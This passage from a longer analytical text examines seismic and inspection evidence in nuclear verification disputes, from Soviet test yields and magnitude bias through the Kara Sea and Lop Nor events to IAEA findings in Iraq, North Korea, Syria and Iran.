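Seismic monitoring allows a fairly good test of the competing views. Many of its records and formulas are public, and unlike anyone in the psychology experiments, the country under suspicion may really be hiding something. Governments and seismologists have argued in public over Soviet nuclear tests in the 1970s and 1980s, a tremor under the Kara Sea in 1997 and another in western China in 2020. In each case outsiders can ask whether those making the judgement had too little data or misread the data they had.

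The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that a network monitoring a limit on underground tests has to detect and locate a tremor, work out whether an explosion caused it, and estimate the explosion's size. The Soviet dispute was about size, while the other two were about whether a nuclear explosion had happened.

### Body waves and surface waves

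An explosion or an earthquake sends out several kinds of wave. P waves arrive first and travel through the Earth as pulses of compression, much as sound travels through air. S waves arrive later and shake the rock from side to side. Rayleigh waves roll along the surface.

Magnitude is a logarithm of a wave's size, so waves ten times as large add one unit. Seismologists calculate body-wave magnitude, written mb, from P waves:

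mb = log10(A / T) + C

A is the largest swing of the ground in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle (about a second), and C corrects for distance. Seismologists calculate surface-wave magnitude, written Ms, from Rayleigh waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle. The same event usually has a different value on each scale.

To get from magnitude to yield, seismologists take explosions of known yield and fit a line to them. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this line for large explosions at the Nevada test site:

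log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 mb − 4.95

For surface waves they give another, which rests on explosions in hard rock at sites around the world:

log10(yield in kilotons) = 0.762 Ms − 1

### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. The US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests soon began reporting Soviet explosions well over the limit. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the Carter administration protested privately and Moscow rejected the complaint. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

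The main Soviet test site was at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Just after the limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests had a body-wave magnitude of about 5.8, but over the following years the maximum rose to 6.2. In the Nevada formula, 6.2 gives

log10(yield) = 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80

or about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

But an explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, produces a larger magnitude at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. The rock deep under the Nevada site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of a P wave, whereas the old, cold, solid rock under Semipalatinsk transmits P waves strongly. Seismologists call this difference magnitude bias and correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitude before using the formula. Each 0.1 subtracted cuts the estimated yield by a quarter.

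| Correction | Where the figure comes from | Estimated yield of an mb 6.2 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Nevada formula as it stands | 630 kt |
| 0.20 | Official US figure from 1977 | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | An estimate from the shape of the wave spectrum | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's preferred figure for Semipalatinsk | 173 kt |
| 0.50 | The correction that would make the test exactly legal | 150 kt |

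American officials learned early of the problem. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Jack Evernden and John Filson showed the bias between the American and Soviet sites in the early 1970s. The government rejected such findings, even though the Defense Department had carried out the studies and cleared them for publication.

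In 1977 the Air Force centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate a Soviet test. This reduced the risk of missing a violation but raised the risk of a false alarm. If the true bias was 0.45 and the official correction was 0.20, the official estimates were about twice the true yields. A legal test of 150 kilotons would have been estimated at about 308, and any test above about 73 kilotons would have looked like a violation.

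A cautious government can reasonably act on weaker evidence when missing a violation would be very harmful, but it needs an honest estimate first. The panel built its caution into the measurement, so a senator or president who received the figure could not see that caution had affected it.

### What the existing records already showed

Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, seismologists at Columbia University, had published carefully calibrated P-wave and surface-wave magnitudes for 33 Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh calculated each test's yield twice, once from its P waves and once from its surface waves. Twenty-second Rayleigh waves, a type of surface wave, pass through hot and cold regions with little difference, so they need no correction for geology. Without a correction to the P waves, the two yields differed by a factor of three or four. The official correction of 0.20 narrowed the gap but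 did not close it. A correction of 0.35 made the yields agree for the Soviet site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 did so for Semipalatinsk.

Hot rock also slows P waves, so their arrival times give a separate estimate of the bias. For decades, Soviet seismologists had published arrival times for several stations, including one at Semipalatinsk, in their bulletins. These also indicated a bias of 0.45.

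Even American intelligence on missiles contradicted the official correction of 0.20. National Intelligence Estimates put the warheads on new Soviet missiles at 300 to 600 kilotons. With the official correction, the Soviet Union appeared to have tested almost nothing in that range before 1976, but to have fired five shots of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. With a correction of 0.35, the estimated yields of those five shots fell to 400 to 500 kilotons.

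One objection was that an explosion can release stress already stored in the rock, which distorts the surface waves. For a while, some seismologists thought this had spoiled the readings from Semipalatinsk. Another objection was that even with a correction of 0.45, the largest tests still averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh attributed the excess to small errors in the formula or local peculiarities of the rock, and added that Moscow would have gained nothing technically from 175 kilotons instead of 150. Their explanation may well be right, but they had not demonstrated it when they wrote.

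Measurement error alone would produce some of the remaining excess. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the readings will be above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that around 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have central estimates over the limit, depending on the method, and that about the same number of American tests did when seismologists analyzed them the same way. The high readings were therefore very weak evidence of Soviet violations.

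American officials also misdescribed the random error. They usually said seismic estimates were accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being measured at over 600. A country that cheats can't choose which error it gets, and its odds of going undetected fall with each test.

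In June 1988 William Burns, the arms control official who had objected to Soviet inspectors in American factories, explained to Congress why Washington called violations likely. He said that the aim was to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt and that Washington could not yet do so. But as with Katz's remark about hidden missiles, being unable to verify compliance is not evidence for or against it.

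Much of the published criticism came from a small group of people. Evernden had discovered the bias, van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a test ban. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated, and its director told Congress so in 1985.

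The shortage was therefore mostly of reasoning, or of officials willing to accept it. The average magnitude of the largest Soviet tests was uncertain by only about 0.018, while the disputed correction was 0.25. More seismographs outside the Soviet Union would have reduced this uncertainty but left the error in the correction. Seismologists later counted more than ten years of wrangling before the government changed its procedure. Van der Vink and Paine think officials had a motive for delay, because doubts about verification helped them resist a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, described that strategy in print in 1988.

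### What the joint experiments of 1988 added

President Reagan wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within about 30%.

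CORRTEX also depends on analysis. For a 150-kiloton test, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, and a slightly narrower one gave 60. The analysts needed experience with that rock to know which window to use.

In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each attended a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140, the yield the Americans had planned. American officials replied that the yield was clearly legal. They were probably right, since a method with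 a 30% error can easily give 160 kilotons for a 140-kiloton test, but they had not made the same allowance for error with readings from Kazakhstan.

On-site measurement of the explosion in Kazakhstan gave seismologists a yield to compare with its seismic magnitude. They could then measure the bias at that site directly, as the Longshot test had allowed them to do for Alaska, instead of inferring it. The two governments also exchanged the yields of five past tests each had chosen to disclose.

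The Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists thought using surface waves and another type of wave that travels through the crust would reduce the uncertainty in yield estimates from a factor of 2 to about 1.5, and that calibration explosions would reduce it to about 1.3.

| Method | Factor | Range for a true yield of 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone | 2 | 75 to 300 kt |
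| Several wave types together | 1.5 | 100 to 225 kt |
| The same, with calibration | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kt |

The larger improvement came from better use of waves that stations could already record. But calibration removed an error that analysis of distant records could not fully rule out, and it needed only one or two explosions.

The United States could have had some of this data sooner. The 1974 treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two tests for each distinct testing area, but only once both had ratified it. Senators declined to ratify partly because they doubted the yield estimates, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. Some experts doubted its value because the treaty gave no way to check the declared figures. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and the White House rejected the idea while complaining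 that seismologists had no hard data.

After the experiments, the US government refused to publish the Soviet figures, although Soviet officials had apparently agreed to their release. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past tests, so outside seismologists could check their estimates. A Norwegian station had recorded crustal waves from four of the recent tests, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within 30% of the printed ones. In its February 1990 compliance report, the Bush administration stopped calling violations likely and wrote that past evidence had suggested them.

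### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997 a tremor of magnitude 3.5 occurred about 100 kilometres from the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya. A year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. At the end of August, spokesmen for the US State and Defense departments said the tremor had "explosive characteristics".

The most useful station, ARCESS, was not running that day. This array of sensors in northern Norway records high-frequency waves from Novaya Zemlya, and at those frequencies P waves are weaker relative to S waves in earthquakes than in explosions. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) shows how much seismologists could work out without ARCESS.

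The treaty's prototype data centre located the tremor automatically about an hour after it happened, and its analysts checked the location within days. They placed it under the Kara Sea, where the water is around 400 metres deep. The estimated area lay wholly offshore under every reasonable assumption about the rock. A secret test there would have needed an enormous drilling operation.

Seismologists then found a substitute for the missing array. KEV, a general earthquake research station in northern Finland, had recorded both the tremor and a Soviet nuclear test of October 1990. P waves travel faster than S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for the test, which fits a source some 80 kilometres further from KEV than the test site and was enough on its own to rule out the site. The P waves were also weak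 relative to the S waves, as in an earthquake, and a smaller tremor followed nearby about four hours later. Earthquakes commonly have aftershocks, but any that followed a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect.

Even so, one American official called the event "unresolved" in late September, and another said it was open to other interpretations. The Pentagon withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present the analysis at a research meeting on 25 September, two days after President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate. When Richards and Kim published their article on 23 October, more than two months after the tremor, officials still hadn't dropped the suspicion.

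The broken array left a real gap in collection, and advocates of more data can fairly point out that a network needs spare stations. But the record that filled the gap already existed. Richards and Kim count more than 10,000 seismographic stations worldwide, most of them outside the treaty's network, so the government needed to know whom to ask and to accept the answer. Richards and Kim supported the treaty and may have been impatient with its critics, but the offshore location was available within an hour, so the delay is hard to excuse.

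The location of a seismic event doesn't always show whether it was an earthquake or a nuclear test. On 12 September 1997 a magnitude 4 earthquake struck the American test site in Nevada. If a foreign government had suspected a test there, it would have had to rely on the mix of seismic waves to tell the difference.

### Lop Nor, June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by 17 February.

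That day another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at China's Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as having seen "additional data since then", and he said there was very little possibility that the event was anything but a single explosion. He did not publish the additional data.

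The CTBTO (2026), which runs the test ban's monitoring network, reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 universal time. Its network can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller, so it could not assess their cause with confidence from its own data. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, had said that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The two statements are compatible, but people who quoted only the earlier one made the finding sound more certain than it was.

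China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the monitoring network's lack of a detection to refute the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). A ministry spokesman called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced a plan to resume testing the previous October. But a network with a detection limit of 500 tonnes would probably miss a test of 100 tonnes, so the lack of a detection is only weak evidence that China did not test.

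NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, took a position between the two governments. Its head of verification, Ben Dando, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the ratio of wave types was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it, and a natural event was still possible. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test.

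The location is uncertain too. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but the CTBTO's published coordinates are well over 100 kilometres away, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs. The commentary adds that a single station cannot fix the location exactly. This uncertainty affects how to interpret the pair of events. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that soon collapses, producing a second jolt, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* mentions. The collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, but the two published locations are about 60 kilometres apart. Either the locations are rough or the events were unrelated, and Yeaw's description of a single explosion does not account for the other event.

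Even a clear signal would need interpretation. P and S waves help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but a mining blast is also an explosion. Suppose a nuclear test would produce this wave pattern at a single station 80% of the time and a small earthquake 20% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 4. An analyst who had put the chance of a test at 20% would raise it to 50%, while one who had put it at 1% would raise it to about 4%. If the alternative were a mining blast, the ratio would be close to 1, and both analysts should leave their estimates almost unchanged.

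Satellite pictures haven't helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive because China might have used another part of the very large site, or tested in those tunnels without leaving any visible sign. The images might also have missed preparations that began and ended between those dates.

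### Muffled explosions

DiNanno said that China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy becomes seismic waves. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried this, and it worked. Stations outside the Soviet Union failed to detect a test in a cavity at Azgir.

Muffling a nuclear test requires a large underground cavity. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that a one-kiloton bomb needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume must be proportional to the yield, a 300-tonne bomb needs a radius of about 13 metres. Radioactive gas can also leak through cracks in hard rock, which would reveal the test even if the seismic signal were muffled.

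How much a cavity muffles an explosion's seismic signal depends on the cavity's shape and the surrounding rock. The greatest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt. Liang cites a US National Academies report that puts the expected factor at 20 to 40 in harder rock, while Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities where it was only 5 to 10. NORSAR estimated that an unmuffled explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes would have produced the 2020 signal, so the same record is compatible with bombs of very different yields, depending on the muffling.

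| Where the explosion took place | Reduction | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 3 to 15 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 210 to 1,050 tonnes |

Experts disagree on which row applies. Rodgers and Bermudez think that a site built into a salt lake suits muffling, while Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. The difference matters militarily because, according to the National Academies report, tests under 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety work and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs.

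The charge that China was preparing tests in the hundreds of tonnes is therefore consistent with the seismic evidence only if we assume that a cavity, which the record does not show, muffled the explosion. Heuer's advice to ask whether evidence would be visible applies here, as does his limit on that advice. Muffling would explain the small signal, but it would explain an even smaller one equally well, so the small signal is not evidence for a muffled test.

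### Searching the old records again

Better analysis can sometimes find events that the original processing missed. Kitov reprocessed the monitoring network's records for 21 to 23 June 2020 using waveform cross-correlation. The usual detector looks for a sudden jump in the strength of the shaking and ignores its shape. Cross-correlation slides the complete waveform that a known event left at a station along the later record and calculates at each moment how closely the two shapes match. Waves from two nearby sources take almost the same path and arrive with almost the same shape, so the method can detect a signal too weak to stand out from the noise. Kitov reports that it lowers the detection limit roughly tenfold.

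He searched an area of about 780 by 750 kilometres that included Lop Nor, using 76 past events as templates. The search found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin for the same area and period lists one, at 10:38 on 22 June. That event can't be the alleged test, because it came 80 minutes too late and matches an earthquake that the US Geological Survey placed about 200 kilometres from the site.

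Whether any of the 30 was the event at 09:18 remains open, because Kitov gives the times of only two events, and neither is 09:18 on 22 June. He took the date from news reports and did not know the alleged hour, so he processed three days of records.

The list does give some idea of the background. Most of the events fell between 06:00 and 15:00, in places with a history of activity, and Kitov suspects that mining and other industry caused them. If his times are universal time, like the bulletin's, the alleged test happened during the busy part of the day. With perhaps a dozen unlisted tremors a day in the region, there are many possible innocent explanations. However, no analyst has yet reviewed the 30 events, and an automatic search will include some false ones.

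Finding nothing at 09:18 wouldn't clear China either, because the method finds only events close to a template. Kitov's templates came from the bulletin for 2003 onwards, so they include none of China's acknowledged tests, the last of which was in 1996. Records of those tests would be better templates. Liang cites a 2020 report by two specialists at a Livermore research centre that such records may allow the network to detect new explosions at old test sites down to a few tonnes. Using them would cost very little compared with building new stations. But even the weakest of the ten tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had a magnitude of 4.9, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so its waves were about 140 times the size of those in 2020.

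### A calibration blast in Nevada

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that the experiment was meant to improve detection of muffled explosions, and that the agency will use the results to check its models and refine its algorithms. The agency ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that these may explain why American officials became much more confident about an event in 2020.

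The experiment collects data that American analysts need. They lack good figures for how often a muffled explosion would produce a signal like the one from 2020, which they need to calculate a likelihood ratio. However, they have already gone wrong once by relying on data from Nevada. A blast there can show how a cavity weakens the waves at their source, and perhaps what gases escape. But it can't show how the rock between Lop Nor and Kazakhstan changes those waves, so anyone who applies the results to China will need a separate correction.

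Unlike the Soviet dispute, the Lop Nor dispute stems mainly from a lack of data. Records from a second good station nearby in June 2020 would have made the location much more precise, and a prompt inspection might have found radioactive traces or an ordinary quarry. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections, which Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on in 1963, but only once it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

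## Undeclared nuclear sites: Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they checked the fuel of two small reactors and reported no problems. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were building machines to enrich uranium for a bomb.

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a particular atomic weight) that sustains a chain reaction. Mined uranium contains about 0.7%, most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%, and bombs use about 90%.

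Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe what they and other United Nations inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that the programme cost $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Because Iraq could hide a programme that large for a decade, a lack of evidence against other countries is not very reassuring. Iraq is therefore the standard example in arguments for wider collection, though poor analysis was also partly to blame for the failure to detect the programme.

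### What inspectors were allowed to check

Before 1991 the IAEA checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. It had the authority to request special inspections, but it had never done so, and Davis and Kay found no record of any country giving it a reason to request one in Iraq. The agency's directors refused to work with intelligence services, so if an analyst in Washington had noticed a suspicious building, the inspectors probably wouldn't have heard about it.

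Iraq also cheated at a reactor the agency was inspecting. Its scientists put uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display and used it to secretly produce about three grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs.

### A method nobody expected

Iraq's main route to a bomb was the calutron, a machine that fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 ions curve more tightly than the heavier ions, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned them as inefficient. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, most experts had concluded by 1991 that Iraq was using centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast.

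The Los Angeles Times (1991) pointed out that governments were watching for purchases of advanced equipment, while the calutron was the method described most fully in the open scientific literature. Calutron parts were not on any control list. Iraq ordered the iron cores for its magnets from Europe as rough castings, chose specifications that would avoid suspicion, and machined the cores at home. It had also considered another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, but dropped it partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. Export monitoring therefore worked to some extent, but it also pushed Iraq towards a method that nobody was monitoring.

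Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons "a major prewar intelligence error" by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. The experts had judged the method by its performance in the 1940s, but Iraq's engineers had added microprocessors and fibre-optic controls, which kept the machines running more of the time. In terms of Heuer's matrix, calutrons had no column, so analysts would probably have fitted additional evidence into one of the others.

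Tarmiya was a large complex north of Baghdad that analysts identified during the 1991 Gulf War as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. It had no air defences or rows of fences, which may have made it seem unimportant. Inspectors later learned that Iraq hadn't needed fences because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area.

The physicist Gsponer (2001) writes that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons. He wrote his report on this only in 1995, after the inspectors had confirmed it, and one correct guess doesn't show how many plausible wrong guesses were circulating at the time. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have raised questions, even though each purchase was innocent on its own.

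### How inspectors found the calutrons

Early in the war an American plane, diverted from another mission, fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. This reaction was better evidence of the building's importance than any earlier photograph, though it did not show what the equipment was for. American bombers later destroyed the site and an identical one at Ash Sharqat.

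In May 1991 the first UN inspectors walked through Tarmiya and ruled out both centrifuges and missiles. Beside the main building they found 132 one-megawatt transformers. The amount of power and the layout suggested calutrons. An Iraqi who fled the country during this visit said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. His account made the evidence at Tarmiya and a second site much easier to interpret.

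Observers had meanwhile seen Iraqis repeatedly bury, dig up and move large round objects that could be parts of magnets. On 23 June inspectors tried to enter a military site where the Iraqis had taken some of this equipment. The guards refused, and when they let the inspectors in three days later, the site was empty. Every inspection up to then had come with at least six hours' notice, and Iraq had frustrated all of them. On 28 June the team arrived at another compound, Al Fallujah, without warning. The guards again kept the team out but let some members climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Team members drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

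Iraq still denied that it was designing a bomb. In September, inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad and found design reports, purchasing records and staff lists. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before both sides agreed to copy the documents. The 70,000 pages that went to Vienna also helped the inspectors trace Iraq's suppliers.

Inspectors also took samples in Iraq and measured their isotopes, which later helped persuade the IAEA to use sampling more widely. But in Davis and Kay's account, the defector's testimony and the photographs of the trucks were decisive. The defector gave inspectors a hypothesis they could test against physical evidence, and the transformers and magnets corroborated it.

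These events strongly support Dewey's call for inspections without notice. But Iraq had agreed to them only after losing a war, and no government would accept such terms in an ordinary treaty.

Analysts may also have overcorrected after the surprise. In July 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of that year without the war. A year later Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Only eight of Tarmiya's planned 70 main separators had been running, and Iraq said the site had produced a total of about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%.

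### Three changes to safeguards

The IAEA responded by collecting different kinds of evidence, visiting more places and assessing each country as a whole.

Environmental sampling is the simplest change. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles that stick to it. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimetre wide contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for a modern instrument to measure how enriched it is. If a plant's operator says it enriches uranium only to 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation. Particles are very hard to clean up completely, so a wipe can reveal work that ended years earlier, while a camera records only what happens after someone installs it.

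The Additional Protocol, which the agency approved as a model text in 1997, widened the range of places and activities that inspectors can ask about. A state that accepts it also has to report on uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment, including calutrons. Inspectors can visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check that the state has left nothing out. This is called complementary access. The protocol is voluntary, so it would have helped with Iraq only if Iraq had signed it.

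State-wide evaluation is mostly a change in analysis. Inspectors used to assess each facility's accounts separately. Now the IAEA compares everything it knows about a country, including trade records, scientific papers, satellite pictures and information from other governments. Several clues that all depend on one foreign informant should count as one.

That is one reason using intelligence remains controversial. Acton, who favours sharing it with inspectors, accepts that this creates risks for both sides. Inspectors may have trouble checking where a lead came from, and the state being inspected may conclude that the inspectors work for its enemies.

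### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea was the first serious test of the new approach. It opened its nuclear sites to inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990.

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. To use it, a country has to dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which also removes another element, americium. One plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, then slowly turns into new americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. If t is the time in years, and we ignore the much slower decay of the americium itself:

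Am-241 / Pu-241 = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3

| Years since separation | Americium atoms per 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 15.7 |

The samples inspectors took in 1992 indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If its declaration had been true, every sample would have given an age of about two years. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

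Photographs of the building would have looked much the same whether the plant had run once or three times, so their likelihood ratio would have been close to 1. The results from a few wipes, however, would have been nearly impossible if the declared history were true. This is the best example of Heuer's argument for choosing evidence that can distinguish between explanations, though it also required wider access, because inspectors had to be on site to take the wipes.

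But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Three separations might have produced a few extra grams or enough for a bomb or two. The best remaining record was the liquid waste that each separation leaves behind, but North Korea had not declared any site that held it. American satellite pictures showed two places that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had apparently buried and disguised. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the pictures to its board and demanded a special inspection of both sites.

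North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year it unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history, which would have been another way to settle the question. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. By June 2025 the agency was monitoring the country's nuclear activity remotely, according to UN News (2025).

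Better analysis revealed that North Korea had lied in its declaration, and satellite collection showed where to look next, but neither could secure access for inspectors.

### The reactor in the Syrian desert

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials said the following spring that it had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and released photographs taken inside it during construction.

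American satellites had already photographed the building, but Syria had covered the reactor with an ordinary-looking roof and walls, so from above it looked like a large box in the desert. Photographs from inside, which Israel had reportedly obtained from a Syrian official, showed a reactor similar to North Korea's. Human collection therefore identified the building as a reactor, which imagery alone probably couldn't have done.

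Even so, American intelligence was much more confident that the building was a reactor than that it was part of a weapons programme, because it had not found the other facilities one would need. The distinction was sensible, since pictures of a reactor show little about what happens elsewhere.

Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found man-made uranium particles, which Syria attributed to Israeli missiles. Syria then gave them little further help. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board declared Syria in breach of its obligations. According to Arms Control Today (2025), samples taken in 2024 at one of three related locations also contained man-made uranium, some of it consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

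The rest came out only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the agency to disclose nuclear material that Assad's government had hidden. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, and learned of a plant that had made fuel for the reactor. Excavation at al-Kibar had also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. In September the board ended its finding that Syria was in breach, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

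The 2011 inference was right, but without access the agency could not confirm it for 15 years. The uranium is more worrying because it stayed out of the agency's accounts for almost 19 years after the raid, even though the country was already under suspicion.

*UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) reports that Israel and the United States had closely monitored a place they called Site 99 for two years. Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored material for the reactor there. Only a week before the inspectors' visit, American officials described the hidden material as yellowcake, a form of refined ore, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). The inspectors found metal, mostly already made into fuel. If the officials meant the same store, two years of monitoring from outside had not shown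 them what was in it.

### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Commercial satellite pictures soon made the claim credible by showing large underground halls there, and inspectors who visited the following February confirmed that the halls were for enrichment centrifuges.

It was harder to establish whether Iran had broken its agreement. Under the original rule, a state had to give the IAEA design details of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency asked for these details as soon as a state decided to build, but Iran had not yet accepted the change. Iran could therefore say that an empty plant at Natanz was legal.

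Environmental sampling undermined Iran's claim that it had never tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran delayed inspectors' visit to Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for months and renovated the building before it let them take samples. They still found enriched uranium particles, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas there.

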